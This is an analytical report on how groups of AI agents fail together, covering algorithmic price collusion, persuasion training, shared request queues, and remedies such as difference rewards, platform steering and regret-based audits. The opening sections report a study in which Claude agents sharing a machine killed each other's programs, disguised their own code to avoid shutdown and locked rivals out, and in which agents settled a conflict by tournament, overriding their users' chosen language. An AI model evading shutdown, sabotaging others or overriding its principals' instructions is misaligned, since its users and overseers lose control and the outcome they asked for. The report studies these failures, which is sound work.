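Agents that share a resource may also attack each other. Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion thread, quotes Anthropic's account of an incident with its model Claude Mythos 5. A faulty setup sometimes started several agents on mathematics problems in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on calls to a service. Many of the agents shut down others using the same resources and disguised their own programs to avoid being shut down. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was stopping them. Their task gave them no reason to want each other to fail, so the conflict came from the shared resources and from misunderstanding.

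In its August study, Anthropic tested agents whose instructions conflicted. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At first, none knew about the others. Researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

Whatever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, cut off access, disguised their own code and protected the work they had done. One agent running Claude Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It recognised that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. An agent that expects such a fight can easily conclude that the responsible choice is to act against the others first.

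Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to take part, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group was episodes that never settled.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage*, relaying a Business Insider report, describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the most combative of six models. They settled about 60 percent of their runs by force, and dozens of their other runs never settled. Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly finished within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs, or about 118 out of 120, ended in a truce.

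In some of the Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic counts as truces, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. The final outcome is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the agents did before they reached it. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model does not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner.

These percentages also do not predict how often agents would fight in ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers set up the conflict and gave the agents full control of the machine. These two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The agents were also all Claude models, so the experiment cannot show how models from different companies would treat each other.

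### What the agents agreed to

In many truces, the agents apologised, removed the harmful code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a human to step in. This left the choice of language to the people who had given the instructions.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents chose the language themselves. They agreed to write the program in all three languages, measure how well each version performed and keep the best. The Rust agent proposed an objective test partly because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to appear to be picking a favourable measure. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up control of the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

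*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes this as a successful truce in which the agents failed as delegates. At least two of the three users were bound to be disappointed, since the shared program could end up in only one language, but the tournament also deprived the users of a say in which one. A user might have wanted Go because the rest of the team knew it, which a speed test would not have measured. The users might also have accepted the tournament if asked.

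The 98 percent figure therefore shows how often the agents reached a truce, but not whether the truce served their users. It counts both kinds of truce, and Anthropic does not say how many there were of each. A better measure would count how often users, once told about the conflict, approved of how the agents had resolved it.

### Who pays and who could stop it

In El and Zou's contests, deception mainly harms outsiders: customers who buy the wrong product, voters who believe an invented statistic and readers who get a wrong death toll. It also hurts the firms if they all train their models for persuasion, because they pay for the training and gain no market share. A firm that is still ahead has no financial reason to stop unless regulators or angry customers give it one.

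In the queue, the agents' owners are harmed themselves, so they have a strong reason to want a solution. But an owner that cuts its requests alone ends up worse off. In the last row of the table, agent A goes back to 10 requests while the others send 90, and its rate falls from 1.1 jobs a second to 0.2. Whoever runs the server can limit everyone's requests at once, which no single owner can do.

The fight over the codebase also hurts the agents' owners first, through wasted work and locked accounts. The harm would spread to outsiders if customers depended on the program while the agents kept replacing it. A truce ends that danger, but a tournament leaves the remaining harm with the users whose agents lost. If all three users work for one company, a manager can choose the language, but users at different companies need to agree on who decides.

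Outside limits on this kind of training are easiest to find where the harm is already politically sensitive. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but let them train the model to win customers and likes.

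## How far these cases are failures of a proxy

A proxy fails, in Goodhart's sense, when an agent does well on its measure while the goal behind the measure suffers. An outcome that nobody asked for, such as a flooded queue or pricing programs that stop undercutting each other, does not always fit this definition. An agent that does badly on its own measure, for example, is a poor optimiser. Whether a proxy has failed also depends on whose goal is considered, because a firm and a lawmaker can want different things from the same market.

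| Case | What each agent maximised | What the designer wanted | Who was harmed | How well the agents optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning sellers | Discounted profit | Lawmaker: competitive prices | Customers | Disputed: 0.2 or 17.5 percent short of their best |
| Sellers that stopped testing prices or left the rival out of their demand model | Current profit | Lawmaker: competitive prices | Customers | Badly: each could earn more by undercutting |
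| Learner and optimiser | Own profit | Lawmaker: competitive prices | The buyer | Well |
| German petrol software | Profit, according to vendors | Lawmaker: cheap petrol through public prices | Motorists | Unknown |
| RealPage's rent software | Disputed: each landlord's profit, or all clients' together | Lawmaker: landlords that compete | Renters, though perhaps not in the recession | Unknown |
| Language models that could not communicate | Long-run profit | Lawmaker: competitive prices | Customers, sometimes the sellers too | From near the monopoly profit to below the competitive one |
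| Vending businesses | Final bank balance | Andon Labs: a test of running a business coherently | Simulated customers, suppliers and rivals | Unevenly: they broke their own cartels |
| Writers trained to persuade | Approval of a simulated audience | Deploying firm: customers. Lawmaker: honest claims | Customers, voters and readers | Modest gains |
| Request queue | Own jobs accepted | Server's operator: as many jobs done as possible | The agents' owners | Well, in the worked example |
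| Shared codebase | Own user's version of the program | Users: a program in the language they chose | The users | Badly where they fought |

The agents clearly optimise well in only two rows, the learner facing an optimiser and the queue, where the evidence is a theorem and a worked example. In the other rows, some or all of the harm might come from agents that are bad at their task.

### Dividing up the shortfall

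Better agents would help where the current ones are poor at maximising their own profit, but where they already do it well, only different rules or objectives would help. To compare the cases on this point, we can divide the gap between the best attainable welfare and the actual result into three losses. This split and its names are this reference's own, not a standard measure.

*Design loss* is what society loses even if the agents reach the equilibrium of a single round, which a designer could have worked out in advance. *Selection loss* is the further loss when they settle on a worse equilibrium, as they can in a repeated game. *Learning loss* is what remains when they never reach an equilibrium. In symbols,

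W\* − W_A = (W\* − W_E) + (W_E − W_S) + (W_S − W_A)

where W\* is the best attainable welfare, W_E is welfare at the single-round equilibrium, W_S is welfare at the equilibrium on which the agents settle, and W_A is what actually happens. If they settle on no equilibrium, we set W_S equal to W_E, so that everything beyond the design loss counts as learning loss.

In the two-seller market from the start of the report, total welfare is 1.176 when both sellers charge their cost, 1.161 at the competitive price and 1.002 at the monopoly price.

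| What the two sellers do (arithmetic) | Total welfare | Design loss | Selection loss | Learning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.473 | 1.161 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge 1.925 and would punish undercutting | 1.002 | 0.015 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Charge 1.925, with no memory, because neither tests lower prices | 1.002 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.159 |
| Charge 1.05 | 1.176 | 0.015 | 0 | −0.015 |

Sellers that punish undercutting can charge the same price as sellers that never try it, and cause the same loss to society of 0.159. A better program would lower the price only among the sellers that never try undercutting.

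Learning loss can also be negative. Two copies of GPT-5-mini told to ignore the future charged about 1.05 on average. They were so bad at making a profit that their negative learning loss cancelled out the design loss.

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers are harder to classify. When both sellers settled on the same constant price, it was most often 1.78, where total welfare is 1.086. Society then loses 0.075 beyond the design loss, a little under half of what it would lose under a full monopoly. Much of this is selection loss if about half of all sessions reached an equilibrium, as the original study found. But the later audit found only one pair in 1,024 in which neither seller could do better, and if we accept that result, nearly all of it is learning loss.

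For the queue, welfare is the number of jobs done. The server in the worked example can finish 100 jobs a second, but it finishes only 11.1 when every agent sends the number of requests that suits it best. No agent has made a mistake, and this is the only equilibrium of a single round, so the whole shortfall of 88.9 jobs a second is design loss. Training for persuasion probably causes design loss too. If every firm gains by training its model, whatever its rivals do, any extra deception results from the rules of the contest.

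Most of the loss in the language-model markets that never settled is learning loss. The four GPT-5 nano sellers, for example, earned less than they would have under competition, while their customers paid more. The fights over the shared codebase also count as learning loss, since the agents wasted work that all three users had paid for. In the July vending games, the sellers agreed on a price floor and then broke it, so they moved between the two kinds of loss. Dividing the loss between the two kinds for German petrol and American rents would require knowing what the programs had learned or how landlords used the advice.

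The market with the learner and the optimiser shows a limit of the method. The buyer always buys and the good costs nothing to make, so a high price moves money from the buyer to the sellers without changing total welfare. All three losses are therefore zero, although the buyer pays about 0.74 for something that competition would have made almost free. A lawmaker who cares particularly about consumers would have to run the same calculation on their gain instead of total welfare.

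### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The split shows where welfare is lost but not why the proxy stopped tracking the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's four Goodhart effects explain how that can happen.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the *regressional* effect with a team that drafts basketball players by height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with skill, so some of the tallest candidates will be poor players. In the *extremal* effect, optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. According to *Embedded Agency*, this effect is harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up.

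The *causal* effect arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of the length of a language model's answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. The last effect is *adversarial*. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy.

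Estimating demand without accounting for the rival is a clear case of causal proxy failure. If sales held up when both sellers raised their prices, a seller cannot infer what would happen if it raised its price alone. The proxy is the firm's estimated profit and the goal is its actual profit, so this failure occurs within the firm.

Collusion has a similar structure, but only from the lawmaker's point of view. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.925 and one cuts its price to 1.66. Its profit rises, and total welfare, calculated from the demand formula, rises from 1.002 to 1.070. If both sellers instead raise their prices from 1.473 to 1.925, each seller's profit rises but total welfare falls. A lawmaker who assumes that sellers act separately therefore has the wrong causal model, because the pursuit of profit serves the lawmaker's goal when sellers change their prices separately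 but works against it when they change them together.

The persuasion results look regressional, since an audience's approval correlates only loosely with accuracy. In the queue example, the server's operator has an adversarial problem. The server allocates capacity in proportion to requests, so the number of requests is a proxy for how much work each agent has, and every agent inflates it.

### Failures that need more than one agent

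Manheim adds five failures that arise only among several agents. In *accidental steering*, agents jointly push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In *coordination failure*, agents clash even though their goals could be compatible. In *adversarial optimisation*, an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model of the world. In *input spoofing and filtering*, an opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence. In *goal co-option*, an opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on.

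Hammond and colleagues distinguish the three failures described at the start: *miscoordination* among agents with the same objective, *conflict* among agents with partly different objectives, and *collusion*, or unwanted cooperation. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another.

The table applies all three classifications. The placements are judgements, except that Hammond and colleagues themselves put the German petrol stations under collusion.

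| Case | Goodhart effect | Manheim's failure | Hammond and colleagues' failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prices that threats sustain | Causal, for the lawmaker | None, since the sellers gain | Collusion |
| High prices from untested or misread demand | Causal, for the firm, where it misreads demand | None while profits stay high | Unclear, since nobody cooperates |
| Learner and optimiser | Causal, for the lawmaker | Adversarial optimisation, but without a victim | Collusion at most |
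| German petrol software | Unknown | None, since margins rose | Collusion |
| RealPage's rent software | Causal, for the lawmaker, if it coordinated rents | None | Collusion, through one adviser |
| Language models that price above the monopoly level | None, since they miss the proxy itself | Accidental steering | Conflict |
| Vending businesses | Regressional, for Andon Labs | Adversarial optimisation and spoofing | Collusion, then conflict |
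| Writers trained to persuade | Regressional | None, since outsiders lose | None |
| Request queue | Adversarial, for the operator | Coordination failure | Conflict |
| Shared codebase | None | Goal co-option | Conflict |

Profitable high prices fall outside Manheim's scheme. He mentions collusion only in passing, noting that the five failures he describes can make it unprofitable. This happened when GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the July price floor.

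Manheim's scheme works much better for the queue. In one of his models, agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource, and the more they spend on bidding, the less they have left for using what they win. Requests to the server correspond to the bids. His model of accidental steering also fits sellers that price above the monopoly level, because each seller's price rise would do little damage alone, but together the rises pass the point beyond which both sellers lose profit.

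Hammond and colleagues' scheme has no obvious place for high prices without cooperation. Two sellers that have no memory and have stopped testing low prices are not cooperating in any ordinary sense. Hammond and colleagues deal separately with failures caused by agents' incompetence, under what they call risk factors. They also take the petrol results as strong evidence that the programs learned to collude, but the price records cannot support that conclusion so strongly because nobody knows what the programs were.

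Training for persuasion does not fit any of their three failures either. The writers compete, as they are supposed to, and their competition harms the audience. For agents that are meant to compete, the only failure in the scheme is cooperation. Harm from competition itself appears among the risk factors, as undesirable dispositions that competition selects for.

None of the ten cases is pure miscoordination, but Hammond and colleagues produced it in an experiment. They trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed a sensible rule, and both had the goal of letting the vehicle through. No proxy failed, which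 confirms that a group can fail without any Goodhart effect.

### Whether collusion is a proxy failure

Someone could accept these placements and still deny that collusion is a proxy failure. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by the optimiser's intended goal, and a firm that deploys a pricing agent intends to make money. A colluding agent makes its owner money, so the owner would want to keep it, whereas anyone who wanted a boat to finish its race would replace an agent that steered it in circles.

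On this view, lawmakers never chose profit as a measure of anything. Firms sought profit before competition law existed, and the law only limits how they may do so. If collusion counts as a proxy failure because profit does not track welfare, then so does a factory's pollution of a river, and any other harm a business does to outsiders for money. Economists already call these market failures, and the word "proxy" adds nothing. Human cartels also raise prices without using learning algorithms, so the fault lies in the market's rules, which let firms gain by not competing.

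The reply is that lawmakers rely on the profit motive even though they did not invent it. They leave prices to firms because they expect competition to make profit-seeking serve customers. Goodhart's original remark was about relying on an observed regularity in this way.

Pollution also differs from collusion in that the factory's profit never tracked the state of the river, whereas a seller's profit did depend on what it offered customers. That link weakens when the programs learn not to undercut each other, even if the firms and products stay the same. We can therefore count collusion as a proxy failure without counting every market failure as one.

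This reply holds only if competition worked before the programs arrived. In early laboratory experiments, pairs of human sellers often kept prices high, so the proxy may already have been unreliable in markets with only two sellers. The German petrol records are some of the best evidence of a change, because margins in small markets rose after every station had adopted the software, but they don't show whether learning caused the rise.

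The two positions are compatible once we say whose proxy we mean. No proxy has failed for the firm, but one has failed for the lawmaker if competition used to work in that market.

The two views still lead to different conclusions about who should act. If the fault lies only in the rules, lawmakers and platforms should change the rules, and firms can decide for themselves what their software maximises. If profit is society's proxy, lawmakers can properly regulate the objective itself. They could ask firms and vendors what their programs maximise and hold them responsible for the choice. Under either view, a firm that profits from high prices has no financial reason to act alone.

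The objection is much weaker for the vending businesses. Andon Labs uses the final balance to measure how coherently a model runs its business, but a cartel can raise the balance without showing coherence. Andon Labs' own proxy has therefore failed, and the company can change the scoring.

### Whether better optimisation does more harm

If these were ordinary proxy failures, we would expect the harm to grow as agents became better optimisers. Single-agent research gives some support for this, since agents in simulated environments often improved on the true objective up to a critical point and then got worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome depends on the kind of error in the proxy. It models the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

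M = G + ξ

Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. An option that scores 10 on the measure then has a true value of 5 on average, and one that scores 20 has a true value of 10. In this weak Goodhart effect, raising the measure still helps, but only half as much as it appears to.

The effect can be much stronger if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are more common than very large true values. The highest scores then come mostly from these errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that, among these top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

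It is not obvious how to apply this to pricing, because the gap between profit and welfare depends on how sellers respond to each other and is not a random error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that the strong effect may apply to nearly any algorithm that changes the complex environment it operates in, as a pricing program does whenever its rival adapts. But this is only a suggestion, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that its single-agent results may not hold for systems able to manipulate their proxy.

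The pricing experiments gave mixed results. Q-learning sellers and copies of DeepSeek-R1 both charged more when they valued future profit. But sellers that worked out what every price would have earned tended to compete, and sellers with a correct demand model charged less than those that ignored the rival.

Very poor optimisers can reduce total welfare more than a successful cartel does. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 2.31 on average. If both charged that in every period, total welfare would be 0.594, compared with 1.002 at the monopoly price. A better profit-maximiser would have cut its price, which would have helped customers and both sellers.

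These results fit together if we separate two skills that "optimisation" usually covers: measurement and foresight. A seller that accurately measures what each price would earn against the rival's current price learns that undercutting pays, so prices fall. If it can foresee how the rival will respond, it may keep its price high. Accurate measurement therefore reduces learning loss, while foresight can add selection loss. Which effect is larger depends on the market and the rival.

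For example, training brought down the price charged by Tran and Yu's small model a long way. The price fell close to the competitive level when the model played against copies of itself, but only to about the monopoly level when it played against a rival that copied its last price.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems improve, but think that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the desired outcome. The language-model businesses show no consistent trend. Claude Opus 5 took part in cartels and its successor Opus 5.5 did not, but the models differ in much more than their ability to maximise profit, so comparing them cannot settle the question. A proper test would train one model for different lengths of time in the same market and measure total welfare at each stage.

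### Faithful agents that fail together

Some AI safety researchers make the broader claim that a group of agents can fail even if each one is aligned. Hammond and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. They cite Critch and Krueger (2020), among others, for the claim that aligning agents with different principals does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Critch and Krueger consider the risks in terms of delegation, and therefore in terms of the responsibilities of those who hand decisions to AI systems.

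Some evidence for this comes from agents that share resources. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark called GovSim, in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. However, the models may have been bad at planning, in which case the result shows a lack of skill rather than a conflict between aligned agents.

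*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how this might end in catastrophe. In Critch's story, companies adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other and sell goods to people very cheaply. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive but machines do not.

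Critch argues that competitive pressure drives this process regardless of which company takes each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one member wanders off. Aligning or shutting down a single company would not stop the process, so he recommends reducing the pressure to compete as well as giving the agents better preferences.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. If a company's AI managers served its shareholders, they would automate and trade as fast as any other company's, but they would use the proceeds as the shareholders wished and warn the board if the company was heading for disaster.

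He further argued that a company can protect human values and lose very little of its competitive strength. For example, suppose an owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income it reinvests, and most owners reinvest 99 percent. An owner that reinvested only 95 percent would still hold about 69 percent of its original share of total wealth after the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

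Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. Boards afraid of falling behind would tell their AI managers to act faster and consult the board less, even though every board would prefer that they all slow down. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much advantage a company gains by neglecting human values, and whether aligned agents could agree on limits their owners had failed to agree on.

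We can learn little about Critch's companies from the pricing cases, because colluding sellers compete too little. Critch's companies compete so hard that goods become very cheap, and competition authorities that look for harm to consumers find nothing wrong. The request queue is a closer parallel, since every owner there would be better off if all the agents held back.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) look for the cause in unfaithful agents. They study groups in which a supervisor agent divides a task among other agents and combines their reports. The supervisor cannot see everything the others know or do, and agents whose goals differ from the supervisor's can take advantage of this. Economists use the term "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal, here the supervisor, wanted and what it gets.

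Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with an employer who cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. On a fixed wage the miner makes no effort, and the employer expects to earn 1,000. A bonus of 100 for finding gold makes effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected earnings to about 1,433. Changing the reward solves the problem even though the employer still can't observe the work.

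Colluding sellers do not fit this set-up. Each program serves its own owner, no supervisor oversees them all, and the customers who bear the loss delegated nothing. The framework fits better if we treat the lawmaker as the principal and the firms as its agents. Rauba and colleagues' framework allows a government agency to set the rules, and German authorities received every petrol price but did not see the programs that set them. The codebase tournament fits more directly, because the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking them.

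Pricing adds examples that the broader argument has lacked, of agents that demonstrably achieve an objective anyone can write down. The learner and the optimiser both serve their owners fairly well, yet buyers pay far more than under competition, so serving an owner well does not guarantee a good result for the group's customers.

It is much weaker evidence for catastrophe. Sellers have no reason to raise prices above the monopoly level, where total welfare in the two-seller market is still 85 percent of the maximum attainable. The owners also gain from collusion, whereas in Critch's story everyone loses, including the owners.

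Profit is also only part of what an owner values. An owner may care about obeying the law or treating customers fairly, and an agent aligned in Hammond and colleagues' sense would take this into account. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected collusion even though its instructions rewarded only the final balance. The pricing experiments show that agents faithful to a stated objective can fail collectively, but this doesn't establish that agents would fail in the same way if they were faithful to everything their owners value.

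## Changing the reward, the learning rule or the market

When agents achieve their objectives and the group still does badly, the most direct remedy is to change the objectives. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer studied how to do this for large groups of learning programs. They start from a quantity that the designer wants the whole group to maximise, and look for private rewards that lead each agent to raise it. The designer must be able to set every agent's reward, as a company that runs all the agents can.

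### Rewarding an agent for what it adds

The simplest solution is to pay every agent the group's total, but this is hard to learn from when the group is large. If 100 agents affect the total equally and independently, each agent's own choices account for only 1 percent of the variation in its reward. A difference reward removes much of that noise:

D_i = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i)

where G is the group's total. The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so an action raises D_i exactly when it raises G. Removing the agent is only one possible comparison. Vidal, in lecture slides on this work, recommends comparing with some other fixed action, ideally the agent's average one. Wolpert and Tumer report that rewards of this kind did substantially better in experiments than paying everyone the total.

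The request queue from earlier is a good test of the difference reward, because all its agents could belong to one company. When ten agents each send 10 requests a second, the server finishes 100 jobs. Without agent A it would finish 90, so A's difference reward is 10. If A doubles its requests, it gets 18 jobs done instead of 10, but the server's total drops to 98.9 and A's difference reward falls to 8.9, so A has no reason to start the flood of requests.

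In the two-seller market, G is total welfare. Applying calculus to the demand formula, the price that maximises seller 1's difference reward satisfies

p_1 − 1 = (p_2 − 1) × q_2 / (1 − q_1)

The fraction is the share of seller 1's departing customers who would go to the rival instead of buying nothing. It is always below 1, so each seller wants a smaller margin than its rival's. If the rival charges 1.925, seller 1's best price is 1.531. If the rival replies in the same way, it charges 1.461. After ten such replies the price is about 1.26, and after twenty about 1.17. Prices stop changing only when they equal the cost of 1, where total welfare is at its maximum of 1.176.

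### Why a firm would refuse

At a price of 1, both firms earn nothing, whereas each earns 0.223 under ordinary competition and 0.337 at the monopoly price. A firm would also lose profit if it adopted the difference reward while its rival kept maximising profit. The adopter would settle at a price of about 1.400 and the rival at about 1.443. The adopter would earn 0.207, about 7 percent less than under ordinary competition, and the rival 0.193. Total welfare would rise by only 0.004.

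A lawmaker who wanted firms to use this reward would have to pay each seller the difference between the reward and its profit, or tax the seller if the difference were negative. That difference is the consumers' gain plus the rival's profit, minus what total welfare would be without the seller. The demand formula implies that the scheme would tax each seller 0.080 per potential customer if both charged 1.925 and pay each 0.171 if both charged 1. The lawmaker could take back the 0.171 through a fixed licence fee without changing the best price, but firms would then have little reason to stay in the market.

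The lawmaker would also need to know the demand formula and each firm's costs, which the firms know best and have reason to misstate. The intervention would raise total welfare by only 0.015 if the sellers already compete, compared with 0.174 if they charge the monopoly price.

Agents could instead transfer some of their reward to each other. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, look for the smallest transfer that makes cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents. If each agent in the queue split part of its reward equally among the other nine, then by arithmetic it would have to give away about 89 percent before sending extra requests stopped being worthwhile. That is feasible for ten agents with one owner, but hard to negotiate between ten companies.

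Between sellers, the same kind of contract would make things worse for customers. If each firm passed half its profit to the other, both would maximise their combined profit and charge 1.925. The transfer would resolve the sellers' dilemma that keeps prices low.

### Steering buyers to the cheaper seller

A platform can change the outcome of profit-seeking without changing anyone's objective. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that direct customers towards sellers with lower prices. The simplest rule, which they called price-directed prominence in a 2020 draft, steers demand to a subset of the sellers and needs little information. In theory, it can help consumers a great deal, even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

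Suppose the platform in the two-seller market shows customers only the cheaper seller, or picks one at random if prices are equal. Each seller then has a strong reason to undercut the other. If both do so until the price reaches cost, consumers do far better than under ordinary competition, but they lose the choice between two products. The table also shows what would happen if the sellers colluded anyway.

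| What customers see (arithmetic) | Price | Consumers' gain | Combined profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers, which compete | 1.473 | 0.715 | 0.446 | 1.161 |
| Both sellers, which collude | 1.925 | 0.327 | 0.675 | 1.002 |
| Cheaper seller only, after undercutting to cost | 1.000 | 1.005 | 0 | 1.005 |
| Cheaper seller only, but they collude | 1.802 | 0.291 | 0.552 | 0.843 |

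Steering lowers even the collusive price, because customers with one option leave the market more readily than customers with two. But in this example the lower price does not make up for the lost choice, so customers end up worse off if the sellers still collude under the rule. The loss of variety would be much smaller in a market with twenty sellers where the platform hid only a few.

Collusion could well survive steering. Two sellers that share the displayed position equally at a price of 1.802 earn 0.276 each on average, and one that undercuts slightly earns about 0.552 until the rival responds. If the rival would respond by selling at cost forever, undercutting is unprofitable at any discount factor above 0.5. This threshold is higher than the 0.39 without steering, but far below the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues gave their sellers.

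In simulations with learning sellers, Johnson and colleagues found that helping consumers may require rules that depend on past behaviour and do not treat all sellers alike. Such rules made it harder for the sellers to take turns winning customers and split the profits. In a simple illustration, which is not their exact rule, a platform guarantees the displayed position for a set number of periods to a seller that cuts its price and does not raise it again. The rival cannot punish the seller during that time. At a discount factor of 0.95, a guarantee of 14 periods would make undercutting more profitable than sharing the market forever, even if the seller earned nothing afterwards.

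*Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) describes a way for a program to learn the display rule. The platform commits to a rule, two Q-learning sellers adapt to it by choosing among 15 possible prices, and the platform's program learns from how they respond. The sellers know their costs but the platform does not, so a single rule has to work at several cost levels. This addresses the problem that a fixed rule may suit one product and fail for another.

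Only the platform can adopt steering, and its incentive to do so depends on its fees. In the example, the cheaper seller, pricing at cost, sells to 98.2 percent of potential customers, so a platform with a fixed fee per sale would earn 4 percent more than under competition and 35 percent more than at the monopoly price. A platform that takes a percentage of revenue would earn about 30 percent less than in either case. Johnson and colleagues' simulations suggest that platform design can benefit the platform too, but a regulator should not count on every platform adopting steering.

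### Auction rules and learning bidders

An auction house benefits from competition, so it has good reason to look for rules that prevent bidding programs from keeping bids low. It usually chooses between a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, and a second-price auction, where the winner pays the next-highest bid. If all bidders lower their bids in a first-price auction, the winner pays less, whereas a bidder in a second-price auction cannot reduce what it pays by lowering only its own bid.

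This seems to favour second-price auctions for learning bidders, and Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found lower bids in first-price auctions when the bidders used Q-learning. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) tested whether the result holds for other programs. It varied many features of the auction and the software at once, with up to 100,000 simulated auctions per trial. The second column gives the revenue difference between a high and a low number of bidders, as a share of average revenue.

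| Bidding program | Effect of more bidders | Format with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | about 11% | Almost no difference |
| Q-learning, values related across bidders | about 12% | Second-price, slightly |
| Contextual bandits, first experiment | about 29% | Second-price |
| Contextual bandits, second experiment | smaller, but still the largest factor | Second-price |
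| Budget pacing, first method | about 27% | First-price |
| Budget pacing, second method | about 18% | First-price |

Contextual bandits estimate the value of each bid from information about the current auction. Budget-pacing programs, which Rawat says dominate on large advertising platforms, spread a fixed budget over many auctions. An auction house that switched to second-price rules because of the Q-learning results could therefore lose revenue. Attracting more bidders helped with every program, but with pacing programs budget size mattered most.

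Rawat measures low revenue without asking what causes it, and avoids the word "collusion". A bidder that lowers its bids to make its budget last can look just like one that has learned not to compete. Each case needs a different auction format, so an auction house needs to know which programs its customers use.

### An audit based on regret

A regulator could check each seller's behaviour without changing the market's rules. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test that a seller passes if its prices are close to the best response to its rivals' prices. The test needs only the seller's own records, because rivals' prices affect the seller's profit only by changing its sales.

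The test measures swap regret, which came up earlier with the learner and the optimiser. It is stricter than regret against the best single price, because each price the seller used can have its own substitute. Hartline and colleagues call it calibrated regret:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(p_t), x_t) − u(p_t, x_t)]

Here σ replaces each price with another, x_t is the seller's demand in round t and u is its profit.

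One of Hartline and colleagues' examples shows why the stricter form is necessary. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 should charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, both charge 0.66, except that the first offers 0.30 when it recognises a customer who would never pay much. No single price would have earned the first seller more, since one price cannot serve both groups as well. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret includes this missed profit.

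The regulator also has to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge. Pricing software that experiments picks each price with some probability, which the seller must record. If the software charges 1.473 in one round out of twenty, the regulator counts each result at that price twenty times and the other rounds as zero, which gives the right average. This method needs results at every price, so the original test required sellers to charge every possible price occasionally.

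*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed that requirement. Where a price is missing from the records, the regulator assumes the demand least favourable to the seller that fits the remaining data. Raising a price cannot increase sales, so the regulator assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untested price as it did at the nearest lower price it tested. If the seller tested no lower price, the regulator assumes that every customer would have bought. The seller passes if its regret is low even under these assumptions.

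### What the audit would flag

In the two-seller market, we can compute each seller's regret by holding its rival's price fixed. The last column gives the cost at which the seller's own price would have been a best response.

| Price both sellers charge (arithmetic) | Profit of each | Regret per round at the true cost of 1 | Cost that would justify the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 | 1.00 |
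| 1.780 | 0.323 | 0.032 | 1.35 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.074 | 1.53 |
| 1.050 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.56 |

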